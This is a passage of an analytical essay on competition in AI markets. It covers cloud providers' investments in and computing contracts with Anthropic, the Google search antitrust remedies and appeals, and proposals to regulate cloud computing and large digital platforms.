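The strongest argument in the September 2024 comments concerned OpenAI's exclusive contract, which has since ended. However, Microsoft's ownership is now easier to challenge in principle. Its 27 per cent stake was larger than du Pont's in General Motors. Size alone would not settle a case, but Microsoft could no longer argue that it had merely bought a share of profits.

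### Anthropic takes money from all three

According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, in November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. All three of the largest cloud providers now had money in Anthropic, and Microsoft also owned part of Anthropic's closest rival, OpenAI. The partnerships had become less exclusive, but a company with stakes in two competitors may gain less from fierce competition between them.

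Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its share offering, gives a much fuller picture than was available in 2024. It describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". A company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1 per cent of the general vote, and a separate trust elects most of the board. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Amazon's stake is capped at 12 per cent and that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Public Knowledge's fear that the cloud companies would control the developers looks weak if control means votes, but conditions on funding may still give an investor considerable influence.

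Anthropic also depends less on any one investor's money than it used to. It raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) puts its value that day at $1.5 trillion.

Its dependence on their computers is another matter. The newsletter writer Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, sets out the minimum sums that Anthropic owes each provider:

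| Cloud provider | Minimum spending | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses the capacity, although it can cancel blocks that Microsoft fails to deliver. Together, the sums make up about 31 per cent of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has committed to computing and infrastructure. Some of the rest has gone to newer suppliers, including SpaceXAI, Nscale and Lambda (Herrera and Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

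The filing also shows that Anthropic increasingly sells through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run online marketplaces where businesses can buy access to AI models. These marketplaces brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). This is some of the best evidence yet for Public Knowledge's original concern about gatekeepers, because the three companies also sell competing models.

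Cloud providers also depend on their largest AI customers. OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89 per cent of the $1.57 trillion in computing contracts that AIStockWire counts. Anthropic's minimum commitment equals about 19 per cent of the future business that Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, had under contract in September 2026. Amazon would have to think carefully before mistreating a customer of that size, a protection that small developers lack.

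### Following Amazon's money

Amazon's investment in Anthropic is an example of circular spending. In September 2023, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion. Anthropic agreed to spend $4 billion on AWS over five years, according to press reports that the FTC cites. Amazon could therefore recover its full investment as cloud revenue and still keep its stake.

EconoTimes reports that Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June 2026, with $8 billion in convertible notes and $10 billion in non-voting preferred shares. Anthropic had by then committed to spend at least $110 billion on AWS over ten years, about six times Amazon's investment. At an average of $11 billion a year, AWS would take in $18 billion after about 20 months, though Amazon must pay for chips, buildings and electricity out of that revenue. Amazon could invest another $15 billion under an existing agreement,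 which would lower the ratio to a little over three to one.

Most of the $110 billion must now come from someone other than Amazon. Anthropic had revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure. The criticism that Amazon was paying for its own sales is weaker now than in 2023, when it was reasonable. The concern about lock-in is stronger, because Anthropic has promised Amazon ten years of business, must make up any shortfall, and can leave early only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the problem.

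### Has AI tipped towards monopoly?

The tipping that Slaiman warned of in February 2024 has not produced a monopoly, since the fourth-placed firm was able to take the lead within two years. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) placed Anthropic, which was fourth in Korinek and Vipra's 2024 ranking, ahead of OpenAI and of SpaceX, which owns xAI. The article said the lead might not last because Google planned to raise $80 billion for AI.

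An oligopoly is harder to rule out. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now lead the field, and few other companies could make commitments on the same scale. Anthropic and OpenAI began as start-ups, which counts against Slaiman's forecast of consolidation around the existing platforms, but both have sold large stakes to those platforms and rent computers from them.

Chinese developers compete from outside this group. Many release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies were adopting these models because they were cheap, easy to customise and worked well. The Record's article on the findings, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), includes Airbnb and DoorDash among the examples. The chairs regard this as a security risk and want to bar the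 models from federal contract work. However, the models are an alternative for businesses worried about the leading American developers' prices. They do less to weaken the cloud providers, which can still rent out the computers that run open models.

The cost of training a model may also be a lower barrier than it seemed in 2024. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in the company's post *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms had contributed most to recent capability gains. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that were ahead of all others, with fewer than 10^26 calculations, and Kaplan said outsiders had usually overestimated how many it used. This weakens the argument that each new generation of models needs so much more computing that only the richest firms can train one.

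It does not remove the barrier. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because a lab needs it to test ideas as well as to train the final model. The lab also needs it to serve customers. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term computing on top of its long contracts. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) says this expense pushed the company back into an operating loss. A newcomer with a better algorithm might train a strong model for much less than Anthropic spends, but would struggle to sell it widely without renting from the same cloud providers.

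## Google's search remedies and the case for regulating the cloud, 2025 to 2026

A new AI company needs a way to reach users as well as enough computing power. In her 2024 essay, Charlotte Slaiman named Google's default placement contracts as one obstacle, and a federal court has since ruled those contracts illegal. Public Knowledge wanted much stronger remedies than the court ordered, and it concluded that Congress should regulate the largest platforms directly. Two of its staff also helped write a proposal to regulate cloud computing as a public utility.

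### How a search case came to cover AI

The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google in October 2020, and 49 states eventually took part. On 5 August 2024, after a nine-week trial, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had broken Section 2 of the Sherman Act by unlawfully maintaining monopolies in general search and search text advertising. The department's *Department of Justice Wins Significant Remedies Against Google* put Google's share of US queries at about 90 per cent.

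Google paid Apple, Mozilla, phone makers and wireless carriers billions of dollars a year to make its search engine the default. The extra queries gave it more data on what people were looking for, which it used to improve its results. Better results brought more users and more advertising revenue, part of which Google spent on the next round of defaults. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Responsive Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025) cites an expert's estimate that exclusive defaults covered half of US queries. Those defaults put a third of all queries out of reach even for a much stronger rival.

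AI hardly featured in the first trial. Mehta recalled in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of 2 September that no witness there had called generative AI a near-term threat to search engines. The first witness at the remedies hearing in spring 2025 described it as such a threat.

By then people were asking chatbots questions that they used to type into a search engine. Chatbots also use search engines to look up current facts, a technique called grounding, so access to a good search index can improve their answers. Google could buy default placement for its chatbot, Gemini, just as it had for search. The government had some evidence that distribution already mattered. In December 2024 AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, handled almost thirty times as many searches as the AI search start-up Perplexity.

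In November 2024, the Justice Department first proposed that Google sell its AI holdings, including its stake in Anthropic, a remedy close to the subject of Public Knowledge's 2024 comments. It dropped the idea in March 2025 because a ban on such holdings might have unintended consequences in a fast-changing market, and asked instead for advance notice of future deals. Mehta also rejected the notice requirement, finding no connection to Google's illegal conduct, so the case left Google's partnership with Anthropic unchanged.

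### What the court ordered

Mehta ordered only behavioural remedies, which change what a company may do, and no structural remedies, which change what it owns, for example through a forced sale. He announced the remedies in September 2025 and set their terms on 5 December in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025).

| What the government sought | What Mehta decided |
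|---|---|
| Sale of the Chrome browser, and a conditional sale of the Android operating system | Refused |
| Ban on payments for default placement | Refused, but contracts must not be exclusive and must end within a year |
| Sharing of search index and user data | Ordered in a narrower form |
| Sharing of advertising data | Refused |
| More choice for publishers over how Google uses their content | Refused |
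| Advance notice of AI investments | Refused |
| Ban on self-preferencing (favouring its own products) | Refused |
| Term of up to ten years | Six years |

The contract rules apply equally to Gemini and search. Google may not require phone makers to carry Gemini in order to get the Play Store, or pay them to leave out a rival's chatbot. Apple can choose a different default AI product for each device and each feature without losing Google's payments on the others.

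Google had asked for looser terms on AI that would have let it license Google Maps only to companies that also distributed Gemini. It argued that it had no market power in chatbots. Mehta answered that Google "cannot be permitted to replay its illegal conduct with its GenAI products" in a second ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of 5 December. But he accepted limiting the rules to AI products whose principal functions include answering questions on a wide range of topics, which excludes AI features in Gmail or Google Photos.

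The index data that Google must share is a list of web addresses rather than copies of the pages, with the dates when Google first saw and last visited each page and a spam score. Google must also share the user data it used to build two of its ranking models. Rivals pay only what it costs Google to supply the data. They can also license Google's live search results for five years, but for no more than 40 per cent of their US queries in the first year. The cap then falls, to push them to build their own search engines. AI companies can qualify for both the data and the search results, and Mehta named OpenAI as one that should have little trouble renewing its eligibility each year.

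### What Public Knowledge wanted instead

On the day of the September decision, Elise Phillips of Public Knowledge said in a statement that Mehta had given Google "free rein to continue abusing its dominant power". The group explained its objections in a longer post, *Google Search Remedies*. The group had wanted Google to sell both Chrome and Android, stop all payments for defaults and give rivals continuing access to its data. The government had requested only a conditional sale of Android.

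Public Knowledge's strongest argument is about payments. Mehta had found that Google's paid default deals harmed competition, and he accepted that a ban would help open the market. He allowed the payments anyway, because losing the money could cripple some recipients. Public Knowledge replied that a monopolist should not keep an unlawful advantage just because it has shared the proceeds. It conceded that Mozilla depends on Google's money but said Apple and Samsung hardly need it. That argument supports a partial ban, which Mehta declined to consider because he had no evidence on how one would work.

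The case for forcing Google to sell Chrome is weaker. Google broke the law through its contracts with other companies, whereas it sets the default in its own browser without paying anyone. Public Knowledge is right that Chrome sends a great many users to Google Search, but Mehta found that Google had not used Chrome or Android to impose any illegal restraint. Courts usually want a clear link between the violation and a forced sale.

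Public Knowledge also complained that rivals would get only a one-time snapshot of the search index, which would soon go out of date. The December judgment partly addresses this by requiring Google to release the user data at least twice, with the court to decide how often, but it sets no such minimum for the index. Rivals can also use live search results as a current but temporary substitute.

Public Knowledge objected that Mehta had professed a "healthy dose of humility" about predicting AI and then "summarily rejected the AI-related remedies". That criticism is too sweeping, since he had extended the contract rules to Gemini and let AI companies share in the data. But the group's example, an opt-out for publishers, is a good one, because it would have eased their dilemma over Google's AI summaries.

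The post mentions Google's AI investments only to say that the committee of experts overseeing the judgment would not police them. This is surprising because a year earlier Public Knowledge had asked the same Justice Department to investigate Google's stake in Anthropic.

### Was AI already bringing competition?

Google thought the remedies went too far. In *Read our statement on today's decision in the case involving Google Search*, Mulholland (2025) wrote on Google's behalf that AI was giving people many more ways to find information and that competition was intense. In *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies*, Melamed (2025) judged the decision careful and agreed with the court's refusal to order a breakup.

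The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argued in *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* that sharing search data would achieve little, because no firm was now likely to build a conventional search engine. The foundation overlooked an important term of the final judgment, which also allows companies to use the data in AI products.

According to the California Lawyers Association, Mehta found the generative AI field "highly competitive", with new entrants and billions of dollars in capital. But he found that no rival had taken market share from Google in search and that chatbots were not close to replacing search engines.

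Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have kept pace with or passed Google without owning a major browser or phone operating system. This counts against the fear that whoever controls the defaults will also win in AI. The evidence is weaker for consumers, because much of Anthropic's business comes from companies, which don't choose an AI supplier based on a phone's default settings.

### The appeals

Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department and a group of states appealed on 3 February, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). Google wants the D.C. Circuit appeals court to overturn the finding that it broke the law, which would remove the basis for every remedy. It says that it won "fair and square" and that Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" the best search engine, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals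 Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*.

The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, supports Google and objects in its *United States v. Google LLC* (2026) that the remedies reach AI markets on which the court never ruled. Mehta had anticipated this objection, noting that in the Microsoft case the D.C. Circuit itself upheld remedies that covered newer technologies able to play the same role as the products at issue.

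The government has concentrated on default payments. In July it asked the appeals court to reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states warned that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Mehta's one-year contracts are weak on this point because annual bidding helps rivals only if they can afford to win, and Google earns more from each search than they do.

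Public Knowledge filed its own brief in August 2026, arguing that independent ownership of Chrome "would open the distribution channel Google controls", as MediaPost's *Google Should Be Forced To Shed Chrome, Advocacy Group Argues* (2026) reported. The American Antitrust Institute, another advocacy group, asked for a ban on the payments instead, as described in its *AAI Urges DC Circuit to Affirm Google's Liability but Strengthen Remedy* (2026). A ban would require less of the court, because Mehta had already condemned the payments.

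The Justice Department and Google asked the D.C. Circuit to hear the search appeal as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. A ruling is therefore unlikely before 2027.

Public Knowledge was disappointed again in September 2026, this time by the remedies in Google's advertising technology case. Another federal judge, Leonie Brinkema, had ruled in April 2025 that Google also held an illegal monopoly in that market. In *The Google Ad Tech Remedies Matter to You, Too*, the group's policy director wrote that Brinkema's remedies would leave Google's dominance in place (Macpherson, 2026).

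### Should the cloud be a public utility?

Two weeks after Mehta's decision, Phillips and her colleague Nicholas Garcia published a more radical idea with two researchers from outside Public Knowledge, Michelle Nie and Theodora Skeadas. *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* (Nie, Skeadas and colleagues, 2025) proposed that government treat cloud computing like electricity or water. It was an opinion piece under their own names, so it is not necessarily Public Knowledge's position. But the idea was not new to the group, since Slaiman had suggested "utility-style regulation for cloud infrastructure" in 2024.

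Nie and colleagues start by pointing out that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control nearly two-thirds of the world's cloud infrastructure and can set prices and terms with little outside scrutiny. They can also cut customers off, as Amazon did to the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Because so many services run on these three companies' machines, a single failure can do widespread damage.

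On AI, they object that Microsoft and Amazon gave OpenAI and Anthropic computing power free or at steep discounts, in partnerships that "lock in exclusive access to critical infrastructure". The FTC's study supports the claim about discounts, but the claim about exclusivity was out of date for OpenAI and had never applied to Anthropic.

Nie and colleagues mainly compare the cloud to nineteenth-century railways. The railways secretly gave Standard Oil rebates of up to 50 per cent, while farmers and small businesses paid the full rate. They also charged more per mile on short local routes than on long ones. Regulators eventually made the railways standardise their accounts and disclose their rates, which largely ended the secret deals. Nie and colleagues want state public utility commissions, which already oversee electricity companies, to impose similar duties on cloud providers. Providers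 would have to disclose prices, treat customers alike and meet common technical standards, so that customers could move between clouds more easily.

The comparison works best for secret discounts. A start-up that pays full price for computing while its rival gets a private deal is much like a small oil refiner competing with Standard Oil. But cloud providers also give credits to start-ups. Nie and colleagues complain about these credits too, and a strict rule of equal treatment could end them. Published prices could also help three large sellers monitor and match one another's prices.

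The analogy is weaker on competition. Many farmers had only one railway within reach, but a cloud customer can choose among three large providers and several smaller ones, as OpenAI did when it turned to Oracle. Utility regulation usually suits a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. Nie and colleagues note that a large data centre can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but many companies are now spending far more than that. Their better argument is that a customer has less choice once it has built its software around one provider.

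They also describe the cloud as a uniform service that is easy to meter. That is fair for storage and basic processing but less true of AI, given the cost of moving off Amazon's or Google's own chips. Common standards would make moving easier, but regulators would have to take care not to freeze designs that are still improving.

Investment is a further difficulty. A traditional utility accepts limits on its prices in return for a protected market and a fair chance to recover its costs. If cloud providers had the same bargain, customers could end up paying for data centres that nobody needed, a risk shareholders now bear. Without it, price limits might discourage building while computing power is scarce. Nie and colleagues do not explain whether they would offer providers this bargain, although requiring only disclosure and equal treatment would threaten investment much less than controlling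 prices.

State commissions would also struggle to regulate a service that crosses state lines, since a company in Ohio may use computers in Virginia. Railways are an awkward precedent for state regulation because in 1886 the Supreme Court stopped states from setting rates for interstate rail journeys, and Congress created a federal regulator the following year.

Congress could adopt a narrower rule that would fit the evidence better, requiring any cloud provider that owns part of an AI developer to offer that developer's rivals comparable terms. This would address Public Knowledge's main concern about the partnerships without regulating the whole industry as a utility.

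### The laws Public Knowledge wants

Slaiman had set out a broader programme in the essay Public Knowledge published in February 2024. She wanted Congress to pass the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which would restrict self-preferencing by the largest platforms. She also wanted vigorous enforcement of existing antitrust law, public support for AI competitors, and a privacy law that would keep some personal data away from AI companies. She wrote that the country ultimately needed a specialised digital regulator.

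The Google case strengthens the argument for the first of these. Mehta found no legal or factual basis for a ban on self-preferencing, because the government had not sued over that conduct. A statute could ban it without a new trial each time. Public Knowledge also cited Mehta's doubts about his own expertise as a reason to create a regulator that could monitor the market and update its rules. Such an agency would have more technical staff than a court, but it would have the same problem predicting where AI is going.

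Support for competitors would include "full-stack public AI options", Slaiman's term for publicly funded computing and models that could compete with private ones. Garcia helped found the Public AI Network, which works on the same idea. Costs have risen steeply since Slaiman wrote, so matching the leading models would be very expensive for a government. Public computing for universities and small developers is a more realistic aim.

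Public Knowledge renewed its call for legislation after the FTC lost its monopoly case against Meta in November 2025. Its post *Stuck at the Start* presents the European Union's Digital Markets Act as a model. That law sets rules for large gatekeepers in advance, including bans on self-preferencing and duties to let users move their data. The post describes South Korea and Brazil as moving in the same direction, although it also reports that South Korea withdrew its main bill after pressure from the United States and that Brazil had not yet passed one.

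Progress in Congress has also been slow. In early 2022, the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the American Innovation and Choice Online Act and the Open App Markets Act, which would loosen Apple's and Google's control of app stores. Both bills had support from both parties, but neither reached a vote of the full Senate. According to the same post, neither had moved beyond introduction, but this is true only of the later versions.

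### AI agents and access to platforms

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping for users, raise the gatekeeper question in a new form. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose AI can shop on Amazon's site. Amazon said Comet broke its terms of service and put privacy at risk, and a judge temporarily blocked Comet from the site in March 2026, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*.

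Several public-interest groups backed Perplexity's appeal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) filed a brief with Mozilla and three other organisations. The ACLU, its Northern California affiliate and the Knight First Amendment Institute filed a second, *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). Public Knowledge signed neither brief, although its long-standing support for interoperability seems to favour Perplexity.

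On 4 August 2026 the appeals court lifted the block. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* explains the court's reasoning that it is the user who accesses Amazon's computers, with help from Perplexity's tool, so Amazon's claim under the federal computer-crime law was unlikely to succeed. The court did not decide whether antitrust law allows a dominant shop to shut out rival agents, and the case has gone back to the trial judge.
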